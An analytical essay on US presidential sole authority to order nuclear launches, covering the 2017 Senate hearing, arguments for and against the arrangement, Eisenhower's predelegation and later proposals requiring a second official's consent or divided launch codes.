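Cardin asked Kehler to suppose that a conventional war with North Korea might kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea and Japan, so the president ordered a nuclear first strike instead. If his advisers had told him the strike would be disproportionate, could they do anything? Kehler first answered that they could state their view, but that the president kept his constitutional authority to order military action. Cardin pressed him on whether he, as commander, could have disobeyed an order that failed the test of proportionality. Kehler said "Yes," but conceded that it would be "a very difficult conversation". The Associated Press based its report, *Ex-general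 says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017), on this exchange.

Corker described an order that came "out of the blue" without any discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler replied that he had never felt he had to check orders with the council, which implies that skipping consultation does not by itself make an order unlawful. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, raised a similar case. Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, the room laughed, and Kehler said that he did not know exactly but that the "human factor" would take over.

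Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked what standard an officer would use to judge necessity or proportionality, and what the president could do if the officer refused. Neither Kehler nor McKeon could name a standard. McKeon supposed that the president would first have the defense secretary order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, he said, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander, and the country would have "a real constitutional crisis".

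Kehler's "Yes" therefore meant less than the headline suggested. A refusal delays the strike until the president finds someone willing to carry out the order. If Blair was right that the war room sends the launch message to the crews and to Omaha at the same time, a refusal may not delay the strike at all, because the commander could object only beforehand, while advising the president.

The legal check is also weakest when the president uses the fastest procedure, picking an option from the president's book, because lawyers have already approved those options. Senator Cory Booker asked in writing whether a president who did this would face any further legal review. Kehler thought more discussion would be appropriate if the situation were completely different from those the planners had considered. Booker also asked for examples from the past 50 years of officers refusing unlawful orders,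 and Kehler replied that he knew of no case where anyone had intentionally issued an unlawful order.

### Feaver on who wakes whom

Feaver built his testimony on the always/never dilemma and warned that a reform could have side effects that nobody would understand until the system had been thoroughly tested in exercises. He thought that coded locks and other hardware mattered less than the rules for using them, and that the rules mattered less than the people. His written statement described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which the commanders may never discover. The unlock code of eight zeros that Blair remembered would be an example.

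The best reforms would therefore give people more time to think. Feaver suggested better missile defences, which would let a president wait before reacting, and communications that could bring more advisers into the discussion.

Feaver's best-known contribution came when Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether Congress should require the president to seek its approval for first use. Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the first, officers have detected an attack or expect one very soon. The president has little time and decides alone, and Feaver believed the system would carry out his order because voters had chosen him to make that decision. In the second, the president, perhaps "in an extreme funk", announces that he is angry and wants something done. He then needs many people to cooperate,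 and their questions would slow him down. Feaver later told Murphy that a large group of advisers and lawyers would weigh in, so the president would not be persuading a lone officer by telephone.

This distinction is useful for anyone designing a rule that requires a second person's consent, because it identifies the decisions for which asking that person would have little downside. Feaver told Shaheen that he and other academics were discussing proposals that would exempt retaliation and launches under attack, and set procedures for checking an order's legality when there was plenty of time.

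It is less convincing as a description of protections that already exist. The president needs nobody's agreement in either case. Advisers can slow down a president who is willing to answer their questions, but Kehler had already told the committee that he did not know what would happen if the president was unwilling. When Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether someone between the president and the briefcase had to cooperate, Feaver said he could not discuss particulars in open session. He added that the president does need military aides and personnel down to the missile silo, and cannot fire anything by leaning on a button.

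Merkley was more troubled by the first kind of case, since officers who wake the president may be wrong. He submitted for the record a list of more than a dozen false alarms and close calls. In one, from 1979, a training exercise looked like an attack. In another, Boris Yeltsin activated Russia's nuclear briefcase after Norway launched a research rocket. Merkley argued that the United States has submarines and bombers partly so that a president doesn't have to decide within a couple of minutes. Feaver agreed and said that in such cases people had judged the warning false and concluded they had time to wait.

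### McKeon on the power to start a war

McKeon, who had spent 12 years as chief counsel to the committee's Democrats, was more concerned with whether the president may start a war than with who sends the order. He said the president has sole authority over nuclear use within the executive branch, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A president may repel a sudden attack or pre-empt an imminent one without asking Congress.

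For anything larger, McKeon cited a 2011 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on the bombing of Libya, which held that the need for congressional approval depends on the "nature, scope, and duration" of the conflict. He could hardly imagine a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran that would not need such approval. The vice director of the Joint Staff had told House members that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear programme.

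The argument depends on what counts as imminent. McKeon's clearest example was a missile on a launch pad, with good intelligence that North Korea meant to fire it at the United States rather than test it. He told Murphy that merely possessing a weapon able to reach America would not be enough. He saw a continuum between those cases and did not say who would decide where a particular threat fell. In practice, the president would decide, at least at first.

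Feaver raised another difficulty, that the Korean War had ended in an armistice and old United Nations resolutions might already provide some legal basis for action against North Korea. He said he was not a lawyer and suggested that Corker ask lawyers. McKeon's argument also does not cover the situation that worried Congress in the 1970s. If Congress had authorised a conventional war, his reasoning would not require a second vote before the president used a nuclear weapon in it.

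Murphy tried to connect McKeon's constitutional argument to Kehler's duty to refuse by asking whether officers judging an order would consider the legal authority for the war. Kehler answered, "Sure." A commander who shared McKeon's view would then have to refuse an unauthorised preventive strike. But Feaver added that officers might decide the president's powers as commander-in-chief were enough, and Kehler thought Congress should settle the extent of those powers and then inform the military.

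McKeon also gave the strongest argument at the hearing for the defense secretary's place in the nuclear chain of command. By statute, the chain runs from the president to the secretary and then to the combatant commander, unless the president directs otherwise. McKeon applied this to nuclear orders but said he could not describe the procedure because it was classified. The exception for presidential direction allows the route in Air Force doctrine, which bypasses the secretary. Even in McKeon's version, the secretary has no veto.

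### Udall's second signature

Udall said that the president is the only exception to the two-person concept in the nuclear chain of command. He asked whether it would make sense for at least one other person, such as the vice president, to sign off on a first strike.

McKeon answered with a lawyers' saying, "hard cases make bad law". He was not sure it was wise to dilute the commander-in-chief's authority by requiring him to go to another constitutional officer, and he thought a president would almost always consult the vice president anyway. Feaver did not disagree, and said that any law that raised constitutional questions would be hard to pass and implement, and that Congress should avoid undermining deterrence. Kehler agreed with both.

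Reif reported that all three opposed the idea, but their answers in the transcript are more guarded. They objected to the legal basis for a second signature and its possible effect on deterrence, but none argued that it would fail to stop a reckless strike. McKeon told Shaheen that he had struggled to find a principled way to constrain the president within the executive branch, and that making a change out of distrust of one president would set an unfortunate precedent for later ones. Kehler thought nobody could foresee every scenario well enough to write limits for them. Feaver was the most open to change. In his written statement, he called proposals for cabinet officials to certify some launch orders "worth considering", but he recommended great caution before legislating.

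The witnesses were more definite when Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, asked whether the United States should still keep others guessing about when it might use nuclear weapons first. All three said yes. Rubio feared that allies who doubted American protection might build nuclear weapons of their own. He also warned against "bunker lawyers" who disobey any order they dislike. He said voters consider whether to trust a candidate with this power when they elect a president.

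James Risch, an Idaho Republican, addressed North Korea directly, expecting its officials to analyse every word. He said the president would make the decision, quickly if he had to, without an "army of lawyers" arguing over proportionality. Bell noticed that this contradicted the witnesses' assurances. The contradiction is only partial, because Risch was talking about the heat of battle and Kehler had relied mostly on cases where there was time. But Risch made no exception for those cases. Corker replied to him that this was the reason for holding the hearing.

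### Markey's case and what followed

Edward Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who had requested the hearing, accepted that a president must be able to respond to an imminent attack, but he wanted to remove the president's power to start a nuclear war alone. His bill, introduced with Representative Ted Lieu, would have prohibited first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike (Mulligan, 2017, *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*). It would therefore have covered the wartime case that McKeon's argument missed. Markey and Lieu had first introduced the bill in September 2016, when, as Bell notes, Donald Trump looked likely to lose the presidential election.

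At the end of the hearing, Markey rejected the witnesses' reassurances. He did not want the country to depend on generals or protocols, or on people resisting an illegal order when the president had hired nearly all of them. He said such a group would be too alike to really resist if the president insisted. A launch crew has a similar weakness when one officer can influence the other. Testimony on appointments was mixed. Kehler told Corker that his former post was not political and required Senate confirmation, but McKeon recalled that Obama had personally interviewed most candidates for the senior commands.

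Markey's complaint also applies to lawful but foolish orders. Kehler's safeguard covers illegal orders, and McKeon's covers wars that Congress has not approved. Neither identified anyone who could block a lawful but rash order, which was what Cardin's constituents had asked about.

Corker closed by noting that Kehler and McKeon saw no need for legislation. Feaver said he would also be wary of it, but thought that reviewing the proposals would reassure the public even if Congress changed nothing. All three supported modernising the arsenal, and Kehler and Feaver urged investment in the command system.

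Four days later General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, gave part of the answer that Kehler had been unable to give Johnson. According to Reif, Hyten told a security forum in Canada that if the president gave an illegal order, the military would "come up with" lawful alternatives for him to consider. This works only if the president is willing to accept one of them.

Congress did not pass the Markey–Lieu bill or any other limit on who may order a launch.

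## The case for leaving the order to one person

Defenders of sole authority accept that a president could give a terrible order. They argue that any rule able to stop one would also delay or block an order the country needed, and that enemies would plan to exploit this weakness. Green (2017), in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, made the fullest case a few weeks before the Senate hearing. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, later extended the argument to milder reforms. Both are political scientists, and former commanders of the nuclear forces share many of their views.

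### How much time a second person would need

Planners built the launch system to respond to a large surprise attack by Russian land-based missiles. The timeline below roughly combines the published timings for such an attack. The president's notification at minute five is an assumed time, since Knight-Boyle writes only that officers could notify the president within minutes of the launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
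|---|---|
| 0 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once |
| 5 | The war room brings the president into the call |
| 10 | Ground radars may confirm the missiles' tracks |
| 25 | Last chance to give the order, if getting all the silo missiles away takes five minutes |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The president has 20 minutes on paper, but aides would be moving him to a bunker or an aircraft while officers briefed him, and nobody would plan to use the last minute. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land only ten minutes after he joined the call. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that he would have under ten minutes, after setting aside time for mechanical and administrative steps.

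Requiring a second person's consent need not use up much of the available time. If the defense secretary heard the same briefing on the same call, he would only have to decide and prove his identity, and proving identity takes the president a few seconds. But the secretary might not be on the call, and Blair found that notifications often failed to reach key advisers. Suppose the war room could reach him in time nine times out of ten. A rule requiring his consent would then block one valid order in ten. If any one of three officials could consent, and each had the same independent chance of being out of reach, the rule would block only one in 1,000. But a warhead on Washington might cut off all three at once.

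The deadline depends on the choice to give the president the option of launching before most incoming warheads explode. Cold War planners expected thousands of Soviet warheads to arrive with little warning, and they wanted the president to have that option. According to Dumbacher, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on it.

Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle why the option still matters to the military. On an ordinary day some of the submarines are in port and no bombers are on alert, so losing the silo missiles would take away many of the president's choices. He also opposed taking the missiles off alert to gain time. Their guidance systems run continuously and often fail when crews restart them, and in a crisis both countries would race to put their missiles back on alert. Weaver's case is strongest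 for an attack that comes without a preceding crisis, since in a crisis the military would send out more submarines and put bombers on alert. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017) said that the country must still deter a massive surprise attack, but that the president would have longer to decide in many other situations that may be more likely.

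A president who starts a nuclear war usually has no such deadline, but defenders of sole authority point to exceptions. Retaliation meant to punish an attacker does not necessarily have to be quick, but a first strike meant to destroy an enemy's weapons often does, according to War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Green gave the example of a crisis with North Korea in which a nuclear strike was the best and perhaps only way to destroy its weapons before it fired them. He doubted that the president would have time to convince even a few congressional leaders. He also recalled that Eisenhower told Congress in 1959 that in a real emergency he would "go ahead" without coming to it.

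Green's example is a good objection to a vote in Congress, and Whitlark added that a debate among 535 members would leak. The example is a weaker objection to requiring the consent of one cabinet member, who would probably have been following the same crisis for days. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes research on weapons policy, says that deliberate first use could follow a long process with regular briefings, or be decided in minutes if an attack seems imminent. The argument about time applies only to the cases decided in minutes.

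### An enemy who tries to cut off the leadership

Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will come even if he attacks the people who would order it. Kehler wrote that the command system has enough spare links to prevent an adversary from "disconnecting" the president from other leaders or from the forces. The network includes ground stations, satellites and aircraft, and by some estimates has 250 systems, according to a 2025 primer by the Congressional Research Service. If the president dies, his authority passes to a successor.

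Green pointed out that this arrangement needs only one person at the top, so an enemy could kill the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command without preventing a reply. If the secretary also had to consent, the military would need a prompt way of replacing him and reliable lines to him and each of his replacements. An enemy could then block the reply by cutting off either the president's line of succession or the secretary's. Adding spare officials to reduce the one-in-ten failure rate would therefore add to the cost and complexity of the network. Knight-Boyle raises a simpler problem, that the president and the second official might both survive and disagree.

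Green and Whitlark also worried about what foreign governments would conclude from a change in the rule. Green thought adversaries would see Washington as less able and less willing to use its nuclear weapons and would take greater risks in a crisis, which might make nuclear war more likely. Members of an expert group at CSIS, a Washington think tank, had similar concerns about requiring a second key, and feared that the added complexity would also make allies doubt American protection. Whitlark shared Rubio's fear that allies who doubted that protection might build their own nuclear weapons, and noted that some became nervous when Trump questioned American guarantees.

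These are predictions about other governments' beliefs, and neither author gives an example of a country that took a nuclear risk because its opponent required a second person's consent to a launch. The predictions also mostly concern retaliation. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator who wants Congress to approve any first use, told the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, that deterrence requires the president to be able to respond to a verified nuclear attack on the American homeland. According to the Arms Control Association, most experts would keep the president's sole authority in that case.

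Defenders reply that American promises to allies have long included a threat to use nuclear weapons first. In the 1950s and early 1960s NATO planned to use them early in any major war in central Europe. A president who needed a second signature might hesitate to use them to defend an ally, or an enemy might think so. But Kehler's own statement weakens this argument. He wrote that the United States no longer needs nuclear weapons to deter massed Soviet tanks, and that their main purpose is to keep other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

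### What Eisenhower put in place of a single decider

Eisenhower shared Truman's wish to keep the decision in civilian hands, but because he feared a surprise attack, he authorised several commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gave the first proof of this, and the instructions themselves, still partly classified, were published in 2001. They are the best evidence of what an American government did when it doubted that one person could act in time.

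Eisenhower signed a general authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the instructions applied to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. These commanders could use nuclear weapons if a submarine launched missiles at the United States, if an enemy made a major attack on large American forces abroad, or if a nuclear attack hit the United States. The permission lasted only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place.

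The instructions allowed different responses to different attacks. If Soviet strategic forces struck the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could strike the attacking forces but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union, as the National Security Archive explains. Eisenhower and his successors wanted to prevent a battle over Berlin from setting off a general nuclear war.

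Eisenhower edited the wording himself because he feared that an officer might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and he forbade them to pass the power down without his approval. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, reportedly passed it down because his headquarters regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. Burr also notes that, apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. A general in Europe could therefore have used nuclear weapons first, in response to an invasion by tanks.

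The public knew none of this. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, talked about delegated authority in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any existed, although he had approved essentially the same instructions that March. His adviser Bundy suggested a public statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The delegation appears to have ended in 1992, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published in 1998 when the first documents came out, cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed.

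Defenders of sole authority can argue from this history that a slow consent procedure could tempt a later president to give the decision to generals, as Eisenhower did when he feared delay. But Eisenhower could delegate in secret because he needed nobody's agreement, so sole authority did not by itself keep the decision in civilian hands. Civilian control also does not require that one civilian decide alone. Green said some critics had proposed a veto for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which would bring a general into the decision, but requiring the consent of the defense secretary or the vice president would keep it among civilians.

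### The commander-in-chief and the unelected veto

The legal case rests on the president's role as commander-in-chief. A 2013 Defense Department report on nuclear strategy, quoted in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, bases sole authority on that role. On this view, once the country is at war, the president chooses which weapons to use, and Congress cannot give part of that choice to someone else. Knight-Boyle thinks a second official's veto would probably not survive a constitutional challenge. Whitlark was less certain about the law because courts have avoided ruling on the limits of the president's war powers. She also expected presidents to get around any new limit, as they have with declarations of war since 1945.

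It is possible to oppose a vote in Congress without wanting one person to decide alone. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) rejects a stronger role for Congress on constitutional and strategic grounds, but recommends that the defense secretary and the attorney general both agree to any first use of nuclear weapons.

Defenders also object that a second key-holder would lack the president's democratic mandate. Green argued that only the president has won a national election, while the chairman has won no election and congressional leaders answer to a state or district. This overlooks the vice president, who wins on the same ticket. Knight-Boyle calls a veto for unelected officials democratically problematic, but also doubts that a defense secretary would restrain the president who appointed him. A secretary who always agreed would be useless as a check but would do no harm to democracy, so the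 objection matters only for one willing to refuse. Its weight depends on what he could refuse. If he could refuse any launch, he might leave a nuclear attack unanswered against the president's wishes. If he could refuse only a first strike, he could at worst keep the country from using nuclear weapons first, though in Green's North Korean example that might let an enemy fire.

Green also suspected partisanship. He wrote that almost none of the people calling for limits had complained about Obama's authority, and that any change would outlast Trump. He was right that a rule should suit future presidents, but Markey and Lieu introduced their bill while Obama was still in office.

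Whitlark preferred the 25th Amendment for dealing with an unfit president. It allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to declare the president unable to serve. Nobody has used that power over a president's mental state, but it might work if his condition became obvious over days or weeks. She also recommended it for a clearly illegal launch order, but unless an officer delayed the order, the missiles could be in the air well before the cabinet voted.

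### When the president starts it

In the case of a first strike with no attack under way, defenders of sole authority point less to the need for speed than to the people around the president. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have first asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would have looked for an "entering argument", such as a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed country, and asked for more information if he found none. "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it," Weaver said. *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2021, nine days after the attack on the Capitol, likewise rejects the idea that presidents can use the weapons however they personally wish.

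History gives this some support. In *A Sobering Duty*, Kos studied each president's experience of the command system and found that most were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons. Presidents also consulted their advisers but did not always follow their advice. However, the fourteen presidents since 1945 are a small sample, and their restraint is little evidence of what would stop a president who lacked it. In January 2026, Trump told the New York Times that the only limit on his global powers was "My own morality. My own mind."

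Even Weaver, who was not very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against one who is "erratic in a war". In a war, Kehler's entering argument already exists, and the president's claim to command is strongest.

Defenders reply that nobody can write a rule that restricts reckless first strikes without also restricting necessary ones. Officials might have to argue about whether an enemy attack was imminent when it was already under way. Peters, who sponsors a bill to limit first strikes, concedes in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* that there is a real tension between speed and restraint. Whitlark thought that a divided Congress might never authorise a strike, even with unlimited time, and that adversaries would exploit this.

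Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons as long as they exist, and she blames policymakers for accepting the weapons' risks. Her fear that the country could not respond if an official were unreachable applies to a rule covering every launch. Her main arguments against a rule limited to first use are that it would be hard to decide when the rule applies and that an unelected official should not have a veto.

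## The case for a second consent at the top

To start a nuclear war, a missile officer would need a partner, a code from outside the launch center and normally a second crew, while the president would need only a plastic card and a war-room officer who accepted the authentication response printed on it. Reformers want the president to need someone else's agreement too. Most would require it only for first use, so the president could still respond to a nuclear attack alone.

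Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen in November 1973 that he could go into his office and pick up the telephone, and 25 minutes later "70 million people will be dead". *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) opens its comparison of launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states with this remark. MacDonald (2017), in *Whose Finger Is on the Button*, argued that the American system's designers meant to remove obstacles from the president's path rather than make him deliberate, although most situations would leave time for several people to decide. Blair said that a president who ordered a strike without good cause would "definitely" succeed, especially if the target was an acknowledged adversary and the president chose an existing strike option.

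A president might give a terrible order because he was mistaken, impaired or reckless. Knight-Boyle's examples of impairment include Kennedy's strong painkillers and Nixon's heavy drinking before his resignation. She also lists Reagan's Alzheimer's disease, which is weaker evidence because doctors diagnosed it five years after he left office. This history shows that presidents are sometimes unfit to decide, but it doesn't show that any of these three would have ordered a launch.

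Relying on one person can also stop a valid order from getting through. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his authentication codes for months. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI found the card in a bin. The present system therefore already has a weakness like the one defenders of sole authority object to in reform, that a second official might be unreachable. The vice president has his own card and briefcase, as Lewis and Tertrais mention, but they help only if he has become president or is acting as president.

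### A vote in Congress

Whitlark notes that Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to forbid the president to use nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war. Markey and Lieu revived the idea in 2016. They reintroduced their bill on 24 January 2017, four days after Trump took office, and again in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Majorities in both houses would therefore have to consent. The bill relies on Congress's control of spending, which is firmer constitutional ground than a direct order to the commander-in-chief. But a spending ban would not physically prevent a launch, because Congress would already have paid for the missiles and crews. It would work only if officers and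 their lawyers treated an order that broke it as unlawful.

The bill's definition of first use gives two officials a role that neither has now. Any nuclear strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president beforehand that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies, so a president could not get around Congress just by announcing that an attack had begun. But the wording leaves it unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as a strike. If they do not, the bill would forbid the president to launch before the first warheads landed. That goes further than Markey did at the hearing, where he accepted that a president must be able to answer an imminent attack. Whitlark took the 2019 version to mean that an enemy had to have launched an attack, which would include missiles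 in flight.

The bill makes no exception for a strike to preempt an imminent enemy attack. James Mattis, then defense secretary, had told senators two weeks before the 2017 hearing that there would be no time to involve Congress in such a case, according to Domestic Preparedness. This is the main disagreement between the sponsors and their critics. The bill would stop a president from striking first in response to an imminent threat, whether that threat was invented, exaggerated or real.

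Blair called the bill a good step in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, but worried about a conflict that lasts for years until a president makes an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons. The current text largely meets this objection, since an ordinary declaration of war would not be enough to authorise nuclear strikes. The problem would remain only if Congress authorised them in general terms at the start of a war. Knight-Boyle also thinks the bill fails to deal with a war already under way, but is concerned that the president might need a nuclear weapon during the war and the bill would get in the way.

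The bill has not come close to passing. After the 2017 hearing, Corker told reporters that he did "not see a legislative solution today", and the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the bill lacked the necessary bipartisan support. By 2019 it had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, by Whitlark's count. Markey introduced the current Senate version on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee. Lieu introduced the House version, H.R. 669, the next day. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), to the annual defence bill.

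PolicySoup's page on the House's Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. Dumbacher thought such bills had few backers and little chance under current politics. The November 2026 midterms do not change who can vote on the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

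### Agreement within the executive branch

Other reformers would keep the decision among the president's own officials. *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) appeared five days after the Senate hearing. It came out of a study group at Columbia University, where Betts is a political scientist and Waxman a law professor. Their plan would require two certifications before a first strike. The defense secretary or a designee would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be necessary "under conditions of enemy attack".

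Betts and Waxman argued that requiring two signatures for a launch would protect the president's authority as well as limit it. They feared that officers might carry out a reckless order, or refuse a justified one because it looked irrational or they doubted it was genuine. The signatures would give doubtful officers a reason to obey, and would make it harder for a hacker, or an unhinged aide with the nuclear briefcase, to insert a false order. If a signature was missing, officers would have a legal basis for refusing. Betts and Waxman hoped a president would adopt the procedure voluntarily, but thought Congress could impose it if necessary.

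The two certificates would give the officials less than a full right to refuse a launch. The defense secretary would vouch for where the order came from, and the attorney general for its legality. If they did only that, a lawful but foolish order would go through. In practice, a secretary who thought a strike was mad could decline to sign, and Betts and Waxman clearly hoped that sensible officials would have some influence. Under their plan, Congress would also not have to define when a president may start a war, but the question would be left to one lawyer, the attorney general, whom the president appointed.

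In May 2025, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, introduced a similar bill, the Nuclear First Strike Security Act. By Knight-Boyle's account, the defense secretary would have to certify to Congress that any first-strike order was valid and legal. One official would make both judgments, though certifying them would at least make him answerable to Congress. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether the country was under attack, and so whether either plan applied. She also doubts that an official the president chose would stand up to him.

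A president can dismiss a defense secretary or attorney general who refuses to approve a launch, but not the vice president or the speaker of the House, the first two people in the line of succession. According to *Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2021), Lisbeth Gronlund and colleagues proposed in January 2021 that the president, vice president and speaker should all have to agree to a launch. This rule would let two people the president does not control block it, and the speaker often comes from the other party.

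Jonas and McWhorter saw the speaker's independence as a danger, because a party leader might bargain over a strike the country needed. They also thought giving a member of Congress a say in the decision would violate the separation of powers. They rejected a role for the Supreme Court, which another author had suggested, partly because judges usually decline to rule on military decisions and justices who had approved a strike could not hear the lawsuits that followed.

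They wanted a law under which the president, vice president and defense secretary would all have to agree to any first use. They included the vice president partly because he might have to take over the nuclear codes, and Green's complaint about unelected vetoes does not apply to him. The secretary would bring military knowledge and would have to get legal advice and share it with the other two.

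If time is short and both the vice president and the secretary are dead, injured or out of contact, the plan would have the deputy defense secretary and the secretary of state decide jointly. Jonas and McWhorter do not explain who would establish that the first two were out of contact. If the president could decide that himself, he could go to the substitutes whenever he expected a refusal, so someone else, such as the war room's duty officer, would have to decide it.

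### Consultation and more time

In *The President and Nuclear Weapons: Implications of Sole Authority in Today's World* (2019), former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn mainly proposed a duty to consult. The defense secretary would approve every prepared strike option after legal review and consultation with the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. A president considering a strike would, if time allowed, consult the secretaries of state and defense, the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command. Where possible, the president would also speak to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate.

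None of these people could stop the president. Moniz and Nunn noted that a president could adopt the steps immediately, without a new law. Their later statement, quoted in Georgia Tech's *Nunn Releases Statement on Nuclear Use Authority* (2021), made consultation "when the decision-making time allows" the core of new presidential guidance. The next president could cancel such guidance just as quickly. Jonas and McWhorter thought consultation was too vague to be much of a check and would probably happen anyway. Hearing from five well-informed people might change a mistaken president's mind, but a president determined to strike could listen to them and go ahead anyway.

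Moniz and Nunn also suggested that Congress could require its own authorisation for first use, through a standing council of its leaders that would already be in regular contact with the president. Their exception to this requirement is much wider than the one in the Markey–Lieu bill. It covers any attack on the United States or its allies that has begun or is imminent, and they did not limit it to nuclear attacks. A president could therefore use nuclear weapons first against an army invading an ally without Congress's approval. The wider exception preserves more of the traditional American promise to allies but gives less protection against a president deciding alone.

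In June 2026, after Trump had threatened Iran, former Clinton administration officials Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake revived much of this plan in the Los Angeles Times. They wanted the president to consult a few senior cabinet members and legislators before any strike, when possible. They also wanted a law requiring the president at least to consult congressional leaders before first use, with possible exceptions for a declared war and a truly imminent nuclear attack. They thought Trump might veto it, and argued that a veto would itself be a reason to override him. An override takes two-thirds of both houses, and the Markey–Lieu bill has never had a majority in either.

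Most of these proposals would do little to prevent a launch on a false alarm, because they exempt responses to an attack and a convincing false alarm looks like an attack. To address that danger, former defense secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina proposed taking the silo missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. The missiles could then not be launched within minutes, so a president could not fire them before finding out that the alarm was false. This safeguard would not require anyone's consent.

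This is the only proposal that would physically obstruct the president, though he could still use submarines to start a war. A milder idea, which Dumbacher describes as "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation at once but have the military carry it out at a set later time. She doubts the military would accept this, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

### A law or a lock

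None of the proposals above includes a plan to divide the launch codes between the president and a second official. Those that require consent depend on people obeying a statute or a presidential directive. The war room, not the president, holds the codes that unlock the weapons, so if a law required the defense secretary's consent and he refused, the officers there could still send a working order.

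Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. In most nuclear states, the people with the legal authority rank far above the people who can physically launch. A legal consent rule changes only who has the authority. If a president ordered a launch without the required consent, the officers able to carry it out would have to choose between the order and the law. The Betts–Waxman plan would help them by letting them point to a missing certificate, but they would still have to decide whether to refuse.

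A lock could work by splitting its code between the president and a second official. Suppose one digit of the code is 7. A machine picks a random digit, say 4, as the president's share and gives the second official 3, which brings the total to 7. (If the total passes 9, they keep only its last digit.) Someone who has only the 4 knows nothing about the code, since the other share could be any digit. Doing this for every digit produces two strings of numbers, each useless alone. Three officials could hold identical copies of the second string, so any one of them could complete the code with the president. Even all three together could not launch without him, and neither could the war room staff, who now hold everything they need to launch.

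For split codes to work, the military would have to remove every complete set. Blair wrote that alternate command centres can also send a valid order, and Lewis and Tertrais report that Strategic Command in Omaha keeps unlock codes on sealed cards. One leftover set would let its holders bypass the second official. The president's share would also have to pass to his successor, and each official's share to a replacement, even during an attack that might kill the people holding them.

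Requiring consent only for a first strike is harder, because a lock cannot detect whether the country is under attack. Retaliation would need a second way to complete the code, and anyone who controlled it could use it to start a war. The safest holders would be people who do not answer directly to the White House and who see the warning data first, such as the officers at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. They would release their share of the code only after confirming an attack, so the president would always need either an official's agreement or a warning officer's confirmation. If a false alarm fooled those officers, the president could still launch without the official's agreement.

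Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second official would refuse a reckless first strike half the time, and that the war room would respect his refusal four times in five. A law would then stop 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of such orders, while divided codes would stop 50%. If the war room would respect a refusal only one time in five, the law would stop 10% and the codes would still stop 50%. Divided codes therefore add the most where officers are likely to side with the president against the law. Neither arrangement can stop more orders than the official would refuse, so the choice of official matters at least as much as the mechanism.

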